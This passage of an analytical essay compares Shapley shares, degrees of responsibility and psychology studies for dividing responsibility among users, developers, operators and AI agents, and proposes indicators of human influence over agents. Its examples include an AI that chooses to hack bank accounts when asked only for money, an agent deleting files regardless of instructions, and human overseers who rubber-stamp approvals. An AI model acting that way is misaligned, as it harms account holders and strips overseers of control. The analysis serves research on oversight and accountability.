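| Strategic backward, developer had read the operator's prompt | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows use Shapley's formula and describe the same deletion. The operator's 1/6 reflects its unused power to permit deletions, so that share is correct in the first row but would be an error in the second. Here the choice of game explains the disagreement.

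The shares in the strategic rows are harder to accept. If the developer set the default before the operator wrote the prompt, the developer could not have guaranteed the file's safety by withholding permission, because the operator might have permitted the deletion. Only the two together could have guaranteed it, so they form a responsible coalition and the operator gets 1/6. Yet the operator never permitted the deletion, which is all that a joint plan to protect the file required of it, so it is hard to see why it should bear any responsibility. An acceptable description of a group's power therefore does not guarantee acceptable shares for its members.

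### One party, several players

Even after choosing what the worth function describes, we still have to decide what counts as one player. Suppose both permissions are in place again, but the user sends two messages, one naming the file and one confirming the deletion, and the agent needs both. With four players, the developer makes the difference only if both messages come before the developer's default and the operator's permission comes after it. This happens in two of the 24 orders, so the developer's share is 1/12. The operator's share is the same, and the user's total rises from 2/3 to 5/6.

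Now suppose the user sends one request, but the operator's prompt contains two lines that permit deletion, either of which would be enough. Each of the three permissions makes the difference only if the request comes first and that permission comes second, so each gets 1/12 and the user gets 3/4.

| Version | User | Developer | Operator | Developer's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
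| One request, one line from the operator | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Request in two messages, both needed | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Two lines from the operator, either enough | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

These effects grow with further splitting. If the request consists of m messages and the agent needs them all, the user's total is

1 − 2/[(m + 1)(m + 2)],

which is over 98 per cent for ten messages. If the operator repeats its permission in nine lines, the developer's share falls to 1/110. The operator's own total falls from 1/6 to 9/110, about half what it was, so an operator could reduce its share by repeating itself.

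The degree of responsibility avoids the first problem but not the second. Each of the two messages has a degree of 1, and the developer's degree stays at 1/2. But if the prompt has a second line, two other things must change before the deletion depends on the default, so the developer's degree falls to 1/3. With nine lines, it falls to 1/10. A modeller could prevent this by representing the whole prompt as one variable, but Chockler and Halpern's formula does not require that.

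A better formula alone could not solve the problem. The game with two lines from one operator is identical to a game with two operators who each permit deletion. It is reasonable for the developer's share to fall when the second operator is a third party, but not when one operator writes the same thing twice. A rule that takes only the worth function as input must give the same shares in both cases, so someone has to specify who wrote which line. The meaning of a share therefore depends partly on facts that are not in the game.

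### What takes an absent player's place

The modeller also has to choose a baseline for each player. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice can matter with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If an absent input is set to 0, neither input can raise the output without the other, and each gets half the credit. If the baseline is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, only the second differs from its baseline, and it gets all the credit.

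In the deleted file example, the developer's baseline has been to give no permission, which leaves the decision to the operator. Suppose the developer could also have forbidden deletion, overriding the operator's permission. If that ban is the baseline, nobody can get the file deleted without the developer's permission, and the operator's permission adds nothing once the developer has given its own. The shares become 1/2 for the user, 1/2 for the developer and 0 for the operator.

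The same choice arises in another form in causal models, where the degree of responsibility depends on which alternatives the model contains rather than on a fixed baseline. Adding a ban to the developer's options raises the developer's degree from 1/2 to 1, because a ban alone would have saved the file. The operator's degree stays at 1/2, because its permission would still have mattered if the developer had said nothing.

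Sometimes the baseline is an assumption about what people would have done in situations that never arose. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) describes a window fitter, Rebeca, who installs ordinary glass when she could have installed rock-proof glass. Ada then throws a rock and breaks the window. Julia could have thrown one but does not. The paper's method gives Rebeca 2/3 of the responsibility, and Ada and Julia 1/6 each.

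Julia gets a share because the method assumes the worst about choices that nobody made. If Ada had held back, Julia might have thrown a rock instead, so Ada and Julia could have been sure of saving the window only by acting together. If we assume instead that Julia would not have thrown one, either Rebeca or Ada could have saved the window alone, so they get 1/2 each and Julia gets 0.

Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann call their assumption pessimistic. An optimistic alternative is that everyone would have cooperated in such situations, which gives every player either 0 or the same positive figure. They prefer the pessimistic version because it is more interesting and harder to compute. Computer scientists can fairly study it for that reason, but it gives us no reason to think Julia bears any responsibility for the window.

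### Can a principle settle the choices?

Baier and colleagues (2021) propose that only agents who could have acted otherwise should be players. This would settle the question of the split request, because the user is one agent however many messages they send. It also leads Baier and colleagues to disagree with Halpern about Suzy and Billy. Halpern's verdict that only Suzy caused the bottle to break relies on a variable for whether Billy's rock hit it, and no agent chose the value of that variable. Baier and colleagues count only the throws and give each child 1/2, although Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. They compare the children to two assassins who fire at the same time without knowing of each other, and argue that we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first.

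The comparison supports equal blame, but it does not show that Billy's rock helped to break the bottle, so the principle suits blame better than causal contribution. The principle also conflicts with Braham and van Hees's reason for treating acts as players, which was that a firm should not get a smaller share for taking over a rival's dumping. And it does not always determine how many agents there are. A company that runs both the agent and the service built on it could count as one player or two, and it could create a second legal agent by setting up a subsidiary.

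Another approach is to choose the players to suit the purpose. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann describe how the players in a single computer program could be its modules, the values of its variables, or its actions. In one example, Ada is driving across Sweden without knowing the way, and Rebeca, who does know it, wants to sleep. Rebeca makes each hour of the journey a player and finds that only the hours starting at 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 13:00 have a positive share. Those are the hours in which a wrong turn could make them late, so she can sleep through the rest. Hours are the right players for her question, even though an hour is not an agent and cannot be responsible for anything.

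The purpose of an analysis can also determine its baseline. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier and colleagues discuss models whose parameters have no natural zero. For these models, the modeller chooses two settings of the parameters, and the method divides the difference between the two results among the parameters. The question then includes the baseline, as when someone asks why a system failed more often this month than last month.

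When the question is about fault, a legal or professional standard may supply the baseline, much as Halpern uses norms to decide which contingencies count. If developers have a duty to forbid deletion by default, the natural baseline is a ban. If their only duty is not to authorise it, saying nothing is the better baseline. But such a standard brings a judgement about what people ought to do into the worth function, so the shares no longer describe causes alone.

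Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They consider it correct for a result to depend on the baseline, provided that researchers state which baseline they used and do not present the result as the only possible one. Their reporting checklist includes the baseline and what counts as a single feature. This is good advice for research, but it would not resolve a dispute between the user and the developer, because each could openly state the choices that suit them.

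One way to limit the effect of these choices is to calculate the shares under every defensible choice and rely only on conclusions that hold under all of them. In every version of the deleted file example above, the user's share is at least as large as anyone else's, because no deletion could happen without a request. But this conclusion can fail if the developer's baseline is a ban and its permission consists of two separate settings, both of which the agent needs. The request and the two settings then get 1/3 each, so the developer's total is 2/3 and the user's is 1/3.

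## Which measures match people's judgements of responsibility

If a user and a developer each propose the causal model that suits them, both may appeal to common sense. Psychologists have compared several formal measures with ordinary people's judgements, mostly using small teams with explicit rules for winning. Because participants know the rules, they probably have the same causal model in mind, and each measure gives an exact prediction.

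### Before and after the result

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, asked 40 people to judge contestants in an imaginary game show. Each contestant had to click a certain number of times on a dot that moved after every click. Some teams won only if all their members succeeded, some won if anyone did, and others had mixed rules. Before anyone had played, participants rated how critical one contestant, player A, was to the team. They then saw the results of 36 games and rated A's responsibility for each from 0 to 100.

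The experiment varied two quantities, pivotality and criticality. Pivotality is how close A came to being decisive, given what everyone actually did. Lagnado and colleagues measured it by Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Criticality is how much A's success seemed to matter beforehand. They predicted it with a rule that gives 1 to a player whose success is necessary and divides 1 equally among players who can substitute for one another. The rule's predictions correlated at 0.97 with participants' ratings of criticality.

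The degree of responsibility alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the responsibility ratings, compared with 0.74 for the but-for test and 0.67 for criticality. Combining the degree with criticality raised the correlation to 0.90.

The gap between 0.77 and 0.74 means little, because the degree and the but-for test made nearly the same predictions for these games. Ratings of players who were not decisive are more informative. In one set of games, A's success was always necessary for a win. A's average rating was 48 when two other results would have had to change to make A decisive, 58 when one would have, and 82 and 90 in two games where A was already decisive. The but-for test cannot explain the ratings of 48 and 58, because A was not decisive in those games.

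The need for criticality is clearest in teams of four. Lagnado and colleagues did not test Shapley shares, but we can calculate them by treating each contestant's success or failure as a player.

| Result in a team of four | Degree of responsibility | Criticality | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone succeeds, and one success was enough | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Everyone succeeds, and the team needed all four | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
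| Everyone fails, and one success would have been enough | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Everyone fails, and the team needed all four | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

Participants held A more responsible when the team needed all four members, whether everyone had succeeded or everyone had failed. Only criticality matches this pattern. The degree of responsibility ranks the failed teams in the opposite order, and the Shapley share is the same in all four games.

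These ratings are also evidence that the members' responsibility does not add up to a fixed total. If it did, each member would have the same share under either rule, as in Felsenthal and Machover's two committees, but the ratings depended on the rule. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants may have assigned some responsibility to luck or to the task's difficulty.

When Lagnado and colleagues tested the combined measure, they let its weight on criticality vary from one set of games to another, which made a good fit easier. The measure also misses some differences between players who were both necessary and decisive. Participants rated A's responsibility for a loss at 95 on average when three other results would have had to change to make A's failure irrelevant, but at 84 when only one would have.

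Shapley shares do better in an earlier experiment by the same three researchers. The team needed C, D and at least one of A and B to succeed, but three of the four failed. Participants blamed A more if C was the one who succeeded than if B was. Dividing the blame equally among the three who failed cannot explain this, but Shapley shares can. A's share is 1/6 if C succeeded and 0 if B did, because A's failure did no harm when B succeeded.

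When all four failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B. The degree of responsibility is 1/3 for everyone, because two other results would have to change to make each player decisive. The Shapley shares are 5/12 each for C and D and 1/12 each for A and B. Braham and van Hees's count gives 3/8 and 1/8. The researchers proposed counting the different ways in which a player could have become decisive, much like the counting rule that Halpern considered.

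### Measures of voting power

*Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) compares five models of criticality. When every player is as likely to succeed as to fail, three of them equal measures from voting theory. The "credit" model is a player's chance of being decisive given that the team wins, which is Coleman's power to prevent action. The "blame" model is the same chance given that the team loses, which is Coleman's power to initiate action. The "responsibility" model is the overall chance of being decisive, which is the Penrose measure.

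They applied the models to the criticality ratings from 2013 and to two new experiments. In one, 40 people judged teams of three with different rules. In the other, 70 people judged teams whose members also differed in ability. The table gives each model's correlation with the ratings.

| Model | Equivalent at even odds | 2013 ratings | Teams of three | Differing abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
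| Credit | Power to prevent action | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Blame | Power to initiate action | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Responsibility | Penrose measure | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The Penrose measure matches participants' judgements poorly. In a team of three, it gives each member 1/4 whether the team needs all of them to succeed or only one, but participants thought a member much more critical when everyone had to succeed. Shapley values would fail in the same way, since they are 1/3 under both rules.

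One of the teams had the same structure as the deleted-file case, because it needed player A and at least one of B and C. The credit model assigns 1 to A and 1/3 each to B and C, the same values as the user's, developer's and operator's powers to prevent the deletion. However, participants judged how important a player was before the event, which is closer to power than to responsibility for what happened.

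Participants also differed in ways that the averages don't show. In the experiment with teams of three, a constant fitted 17 of the 40 participants better than any of the five models. Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) found large individual differences when real money was involved. In their experiment, five voters decided one after another how to divide money between themselves and five recipients, who could then reward or punish each voter. Overall, the recipients responded to how a voter had voted and whether the vote was decisive, but not to who had voted first.

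The formal measures omit other influences on people's judgements. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues modelled judgements about committee votes by combining a vote's causal role with what it reveals about the voter's character. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who?*, found that judgements of responsibility also depend on how easily someone else could have taken a person's place. This affects the choice of baseline. If someone else would have made the same request, people may compare the user with that person rather than with no request.

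### Dividing gold

None of these experiments compares ratings of responsibility with Shapley shares. The nearest test concerns rewards. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, d'Eon and Larson (2020) told participants that Alice, Bob and Charlie had earned 60 pieces of gold by playing a video game together. A table showed what each player and each pair could have earned, and participants decided how to divide the gold. The two experiments had 75 and 74 participants.

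Players in equal roles received equal amounts in 87 per cent of the relevant divisions, as symmetry requires. Far fewer divisions met the null player condition, which gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Across the four games that included such a player, only 11 per cent of divisions gave that player nothing. In one of these games, A could earn 20 alone and 60 with B, B could earn nothing alone, and C never added anything. The Shapley value gives them 40, 20 and 0.

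Participants' divisions often violated additivity as well. Several games differed only in ways that should not have affected an additive division, but participants kept their divisions the same in only 58 per cent of comparisons, and most of these unchanged divisions came from people who always split the gold equally. Participants also gave much more weight to what each player could earn alone than the Shapley value does, and in four games nobody chose the Shapley division.

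These results are a poor guide to responsibility. Players of such games often share their winnings equally, as one participant pointed out, and giving some gold to a companion who added nothing is different from blaming a bystander. In an earlier experiment by De Clippel and Rozen, where nobody could earn anything alone, the divisions fell between an equal split and the Shapley value. The deleted file is a similar case, because no party could have caused the deletion alone.

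*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests that Shapley shares may also conflict with intuition by assigning more blame to agents who contribute more to a joint task. This is plausible when the harm is a by-product of useful work, but d'Eon and Larson's experiments involved no harm, so they cannot test it.

### A user, an AI and a developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies that used a story about an AI agent and hundreds of hacked bank accounts. British and American participants rated each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the outcome on separate scales from 0 to 100. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party.

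In the first study, which had 50 participants, the user only asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to hack the accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's causality at 80.4 and the user's at 42.2. A second study repeated this version with new participants and added one in which the user told the AI to hack the bank. In the added version, the user was rated higher than the AI, at 82 compared with 62.2. The table shows causality ratings from the second study onwards.

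| Version of the story | Person who gave or received the instruction | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| AI tells a person to hack | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
| AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
| User tells the AI to hack, developer added | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer added | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

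If we model both the instruction and the hacking as necessary, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2 in all four two-party versions. Yet the ratings range from 27.4 to 92.7. Participants may not have believed that the instruction was strictly necessary, but the study in which the person and the AI swapped roles shows that this cannot be the whole explanation.

Neither formula depends on whether a player is a person or a program, so replacing a person with an AI should make no difference. But a person who vaguely asked for money got a responsibility rating of 50.9, and an AI that did the same got 27.4. Participants gave similar estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the request, at 41 and 46 out of 100. Carro and Lagnado suggest that perceived autonomy explains the difference. People may see an AI that follows orders as a tool, but expect a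 person to be able to refuse.

The effect of adding a developer was less clear. When the AI chose to hack, adding a developer who had failed to do proper security tests lowered the user's rating from 50.9 to 38.1, while the AI's rating did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human affects only judgements about other humans. This is too strong, because the changes in the two ratings did not differ significantly. When the user had ordered the hack, adding a developer did not lower the user's causality rating.

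Adding a developer to the story also raised participants' estimate of how likely the losses would have been without the user, from 41 to 57. Someone who rejects a fixed total could accept that as a reason for a lower rating, so the drop to 38.1 is not necessarily the pie fallacy. But the higher estimate does not explain everything, because when the user ordered the hack, the corresponding estimate rose from 24 to 59 and the user's causality rating stayed high.

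The last study added no one to the story but split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the user's causality rating fell to 25.0, about half its value in the undivided version. The user's Shapley share would also fall, from 1/2 to 1/3, if each component counted as a player, while the user's degree of responsibility would stay at 1. But when the user had ordered the hack, dividing the AI did not lower the user's rating, so neither measure fits the ratings in both cases.

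### Totals above 100

With the developer included, the average causality ratings add up to 193 when the AI chose to hack and 218 when the user ordered it. These totals alone don't show that people reject a fixed total, because people rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100. Someone who thinks the developer contributed half and the AI and the user a quarter each could give marks of 80, 40 and 40, which add up to 160.

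d’Eon and Larson's method has the opposite problem. Participants could not submit a division until they had given away all 60 pieces of gold, so the results had to have a fixed total whatever the participants thought. Comparing equal-sized teams under different rules, as Lagnado and colleagues did, is a better test, because it works however people use the scale.

### Description and justification

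Such experiments can help decide whether a number should be called "responsibility" in the everyday sense. If people distinguish a team that needed everyone from a team that needed only one success, calling a member's Shapley share "responsibility" will mislead them. The degree of responsibility also needs a warning, because it sometimes ranks cases in the opposite order to people's judgements.

The experiments cannot establish who ought to be held responsible. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 out of 100, but this does not show that a program can deserve blame or that its developer should pay less. Carro and Lagnado describe their work as explanatory, not normative. Legal decisions about causation often rely on common sense, so the ratings may still help to predict how juries will see a case.

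People may also mean different things by responsibility. *A Difference-Making Framework* argues that some apparently irrational judgements may come from researchers treating several distinct concepts as one. When Carro and Lagnado asked about causality and blame separately, the AI that hacked the bank on the user's orders scored 62 for causality but only 47 for blame.

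## What an indicator of human influence over AI agents should track

Carro and Lagnado's participants judged a theft that had already happened. A government or company may instead want a figure to track from month to month, to see whether people still steer the AI agents working for them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give one reason to do this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need human labour and thought. If AI takes over those roles, people could gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing power, and might never recover it.

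To detect a loss of human influence early, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount of money AI spends without supervision and the complexity of legislation. They leave open how to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence.

The share of work that AI does does not show how much influence people keep, because a company can hand over the work, the review of the work and the decisions separately. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models now write over 90 per cent of the code that the company adds to its codebase, but finds that decisions have moved to AI less than work or review has. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separately judged how much work an AI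 should do and where authority over consequential decisions should lie. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency as the practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. By that definition, people keep their agency when they delegate a task that they can take back.

### Sixteen versions of one task

A credit share might seem to be a suitable indicator, since it could measure what fraction of an agent's behaviour comes from its users. The natural players are the agent's training, the developer's defaults, the operator's system prompt and the user's instructions. Four players form 2⁴ = 16 coalitions, so a researcher would run one version of the task for each coalition, record how often the outcome occurs, and put the frequencies into Shapley's formula.

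Calculations of this size are practical. In a similar calculation, *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) computes exact Banzhaf values, the Penrose measure applied to a model's output, for four fields of a prompt. It uses the log-probability of each possible numerical answer as the worth.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single run of each version is not enough. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of Shapley's axioms can fail when the model's output is sampled repeatedly. For example, if a program queries the model again each time the formula needs a worth, two estimates of the same worth may differ, and the shares may no longer add up to the total. Estimating each worth once, from many runs, and reusing that estimate throughout makes the shares add up again. With 100 runs of each version, or 1,600 in all, the standard error of each Shapley value is at most about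 0.03. This is precise enough to detect a large loss of influence, but not a change of 0.01 or 0.02.

Some versions may also be impossible, because a prompt cannot contain two alternatives for the same component, such as a formal and an informal style. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) therefore averages a component's contribution only over the prompts in which it could appear.

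The version without training is harder to define, because "no training" has no obvious meaning. A neural network with random weights produces gibberish and deletes nothing. If that is the baseline, training is as necessary to deleting the file as the user's request, and the shares are 5/12 each for training and the user and 1/12 each for the two permissions. The researcher could instead substitute last year's model. If that model would also have deleted the file, training's share is 0 and the other shares return to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Since the developer also trained the model, its total is 1/2 with the random network and 1/6 with last year's model. Each total is correct for its baseline, but neither is the fraction of the behaviour that "comes from" training.

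### How current systems divide credit among AI agents

Researchers already use credit of this kind to train teams of AI agents. In a typical team, a planner divides a question into parts and workers search for the answers. If the trainer rewards every agent whenever the final answer is right, an agent that did nothing useful gets the same reward as one that found the crucial fact.

SHARP, a training method from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), gives each agent an additional reward that its designers call Shapley-based. Let R be 1 if the team's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The additional reward for worker m is

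creditₘ = R(full record) − R(record without m),

where the method masks worker m's part of the record and keeps the other agents and their interactions.

This is the worker's marginal contribution to all the others together, which is only one term in Shapley's formula. In a team of n agents, Shapley's formula weights that term by 1/n and adds the contributions to smaller coalitions. SHARP weights it by 1 and omits the rest, because calculating them all would take too long. If two workers find the same document and either copy would have been enough, both get 0 because removing one changes nothing, whereas Shapley's formula would give them equal positive credit. If three workers are all indispensable, each gets 1, and the credits add up to 3. For the deleted file, SHARP's formula amounts to the but-for test.

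SHARP calculates the planner's credit differently, by replacing negative worker credits with 0, taking the average and multiplying it by an adjustable constant. It never removes the planner to see what would happen. A planner whose workers all duplicate one another therefore gets no credit of this kind, even if the team could not have started without its plan.

These departures mean that SHARP's reward is not a Shapley value, but the test results show that it is useful in training. Every agent also gets a reward when the team succeeds and another for using its tools correctly, so redundant workers still receive some reward. On four tests of research and question answering, SHARP scored 32.6 per cent on average, compared with 30.8 per cent for the best earlier method tested. The proportion of harmful workers fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent.

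In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using the full Shapley formula. To find a coalition's worth, they replay the record up to the absent agent's first turn. A baseline, such as silence or a frozen reference model, then takes that agent's place, and the remaining agents write new messages with the same random seeds as before. The remaining agents can therefore adapt to the absence, which SHARP's masking doesn't allow. Yang and colleagues divide credit this way only when the team succeeds. When it fails, they look for the first error and compare attempts to repair it.

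Under Yang and colleagues' formula, if two agents could each have solved the task alone and the baseline would have failed, each gets half the credit. This contradicts their claim that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost none. They also say that the credits add up to the team's score, which is true only if a team of baseline agents would score 0. If the baseline team would score 0.3 and the real team scores 0.9, the credits add up to only 0.6. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

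*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines causal-model interventions with Shapley values estimated from a sample of joining orders. It explains the behaviour of agents that have already learned a task, and adds a measure of whether the team achieves more together than its members do separately. Weinberg reports an average credit of 5.07, with a standard deviation below 0.05, as evidence of accurate attribution. The small standard deviation shows that the credits vary little, but testing their accuracy would require cases in which the right credits are known independently.

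Credit can be assigned without a reward to divide. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures how one agent's action changes its teammates' next choices. In its example, an agent steps on a key that unlocks a shorter path for its partner. The partner gains an option and becomes more certain which way to go. The method can give the first agent credit for that certainty, averaged over the orders in which the agents might act.

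This works for teammates with a common aim, but it would be a risky way to measure an AI's effect on people. An assistant that talks a user into one option also makes the user's choice more certain, so it could get credit for helping when it had reduced the user's independence.

### Three cases that separate the measures

Besides credit shares, an indicator could track the difference a party actually made, as the but-for test does, or the party's ability to change the outcome through any action open to it. It could also track responsibility, and the measure called "degree of responsibility" can represent the causal part of it.

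Suppose an agent must get a person's approval before each action, and the person approves everything unread. Each action needs both the agent's proposal and the person's approval, so the person's share is 1/2. Refusing would have prevented the action, so the actual difference and the degree of responsibility are both 1. A script that always clicked "approve" could replace the person without changing what the agent does, yet these numbers suggest that the person has a great deal of influence.

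In another office, the agent acts without asking, but a person can stop it at any time and never does. The action happens only if the agent acts and the person doesn't intervene, so the person again gets 1/2 if not intervening counts as a contribution. If only positive acts count, the person gets 0. The log of actions would be the same whether the person reads everything and agrees with it or is absent. The two cases still differ in the person's ability, because only a careful reader would stop a harmful action.

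The developer and operator of the agent that deleted the file are a case of duplicate defaults. Neither could have saved the file by withholding its permission alone, but they could have saved it if both had withheld permission. A regulator who tested each company separately would conclude that neither could prevent deletions, so a test of ability has to cover groups as well. It also has to cover every available action, such as forbidding deletion outright.

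| Measure | Approves everything unread | Never intervenes but could | Each company with a duplicate permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit share | 1/2 | 1/2, or 0 if only positive acts count | 1/6 |
| Actual difference | 1 compared with refusing, 0 compared with automatic approval | 1 compared with stopping the agent, 0 compared with an empty chair | 0 |
| Ability to prevent a harmful action | None if only reading would reveal the harm | Depends on whether the person is watching | None alone, complete together |
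| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The actual difference a person makes depends on the baseline, as with any measure that uses one. To find out whether human oversight has any effect, the relevant baselines are automatic approval and having no person in the role, because they show what would happen if the company removed the person and let the agent carry on.

### An agent that follows half its instructions

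Another weakness of a share as an indicator is that it can stay the same while everyone's influence falls. In the original deleted-file example, the agent follows its instructions in every run.

Now suppose the agent follows its instructions in only half the runs and does nothing in the rest. Every coalition that used to be worth 1 is now worth 0.5, so every Shapley value halves.

| | Follows instructions in all runs | Follows instructions in half the runs |
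|---|---|---|
| Probability of deletion with everyone's input | 1 | 0.5 |
| User's Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Developer's and operator's Shapley values | 0.17 each | 0.08 each |
| User's credit share | 67% | 67% |

The user's influence over the file has halved, but their share is still 67 per cent because total influence has halved too. A company that published only the shares could report that its users had as much influence as before.

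The agent might instead delete the file in the other half of the runs regardless of what anyone wants. The file then has a 0.5 chance of deletion without any input and is certain to be deleted if the user asks and has permission. Together, the request and the permission raise the chance by 0.5, so the values and shares are the same as in the right-hand column. But a log of permitted requests would show that the agent had carried out every one, so the problem would be visible only in runs without a request.

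Shares track human influence better if the agent's training is counted as a player. With a random network as the baseline, training and the user each start with a share of 5/12 (42 per cent). If the trained agent deletes the file in half the runs regardless, training alone has a worth of 0.5. Its share rises to 17/24 (71 per cent) and the user's falls to 5/24 (21 per cent). But if the agent does nothing in those runs, the user's share stays at 42 per cent. A share can therefore show that influence has passed to another player, but not that it has disappeared.

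Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about both relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous while AI systems direct a growing part of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. A share is a natural measure of the relative kind, but measuring the absolute kind requires an absolute figure.

The user's Shapley value of 0.33 does not distinguish between two kinds of limited control. When the agent does nothing in half the runs, the user can ensure that the file survives by not asking for its deletion. When the agent deletes the file regardless of the request in half the runs, the user can ensure that it is deleted but has only an even chance of keeping it. The second case matters much more to anyone worried about losing control of AI. An indicator should therefore report the ability to prevent an outcome separately from the ability to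 bring it about, as Coleman did for voters.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

One way to measure ability directly is to ask how many different goals a person could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum runs over the goals g that the person might have and V(g) is the probability of reaching g if the person wanted to. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable control, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

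Suppose the possible goals for the file are deletion and survival, and permission is in place. With a fully obedient agent, the user can reach either goal for certain and has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If the agent follows instructions in only half the runs, the user can reach one goal with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.5, which gives log₂(1 + 0.25), or 0.32 bits. The result is the same whether the agent does nothing in the other runs or deletes the file, because the formula treats all goals alike. It therefore measures the user's loss of influence but not the greater danger of an agent that deletes the file regardless of instructions.

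Heitzig and Potham propose this measure to replace "empowerment", which is based on how much information a person's actions can transmit to the state of the world. Empowerment is also 0.32 bits in this example, but it doesn't account for goals or for people's limited ability to choose well.

A measure for a whole population needs a further choice. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) combine individual figures so that gains by the powerful cannot easily offset losses by the weak. If W₁, W₂ and so on are the individual figures, their simplest version is

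P = −log₂(2^(−W₁) + 2^(−W₂) + …).

Two people with 1 bit each give a total of 0, whereas one person with 2 bits and another with none give −0.32. A simple average would be the same in both cases, so it would miss a transfer of influence from most people to a few who own the agents.

Heitzig and Potham designed these measures as goals for an AI system to pursue, not as statistics for a regulator. Calculating them requires a model of the world and a model of how people behave. These models are hard to build for a whole economy but manageable for a single agent with a few possible actions.

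### What a person adds to the machine's output

Other measures look at what people actually contribute over many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's comparative responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Z is the whole system's action, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the machine's output. Douer and Meyer assume that nothing else in the system is random, so this remaining uncertainty must come from the person.

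Suppose a machine recommends acting in half of all cases, and a person overrides one in ten of its recommendations to act and one in ten of its recommendations not to act. The uncertainty about the action is 1 bit before we see the recommendation and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the person's score is 0.47. Someone who approves every recommendation or never intervenes scores 0, because the machine's output then fully determines the action.

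Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. Operators rely more on the machine the better it is. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's score is below 0.2, and when it is over three times as good, the score is close to 0. This holds whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only abort it. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee the human a meaningful role.

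They also criticise the use of Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k + 1) for this purpose, because it describes one known event in a deterministic model. A designer choosing between systems needs an average over future events, many of them uncertain. Their own formula gives that average, but only for a system that behaves consistently over time. The weapon example also assumes a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is, so it does not predict how a tired or bored operator would behave.

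A low score is a good warning that people may be approving actions without thinking, but the score has three weaknesses as a general measure of influence. It is 1 for an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin, and 0 for an expert who checks every recommendation of an excellent machine and rightly agrees each time. Most importantly for AI agents, it leaves out any influence that reaches the outcome through the machine. If a user sets an agent's goal and the agent carries it out perfectly, the agent's output determines the action and the user scores 0, the same score the user could get if the agent completely ignored their wishes.

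### Payment, repair, liability and control

When several companies' agents complete a job together, credit shares are a sensible way to divide the client's whole payment, because the differences the companies actually made may not add up to the fee. The companies can agree in advance on the players and baselines, which removes the main source of dispute, and the shares don't need to measure anything beyond what the contract specifies.

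An engineer investigating a failure needs to know which change would have prevented it. The actual difference answers this question, and the engineer can often find it by rerunning the task without one component. When components duplicate each other, the engineer also has to remove them in groups. For the deleted file, learning that both permissions would have to be removed is more useful than two shares of 1/6.

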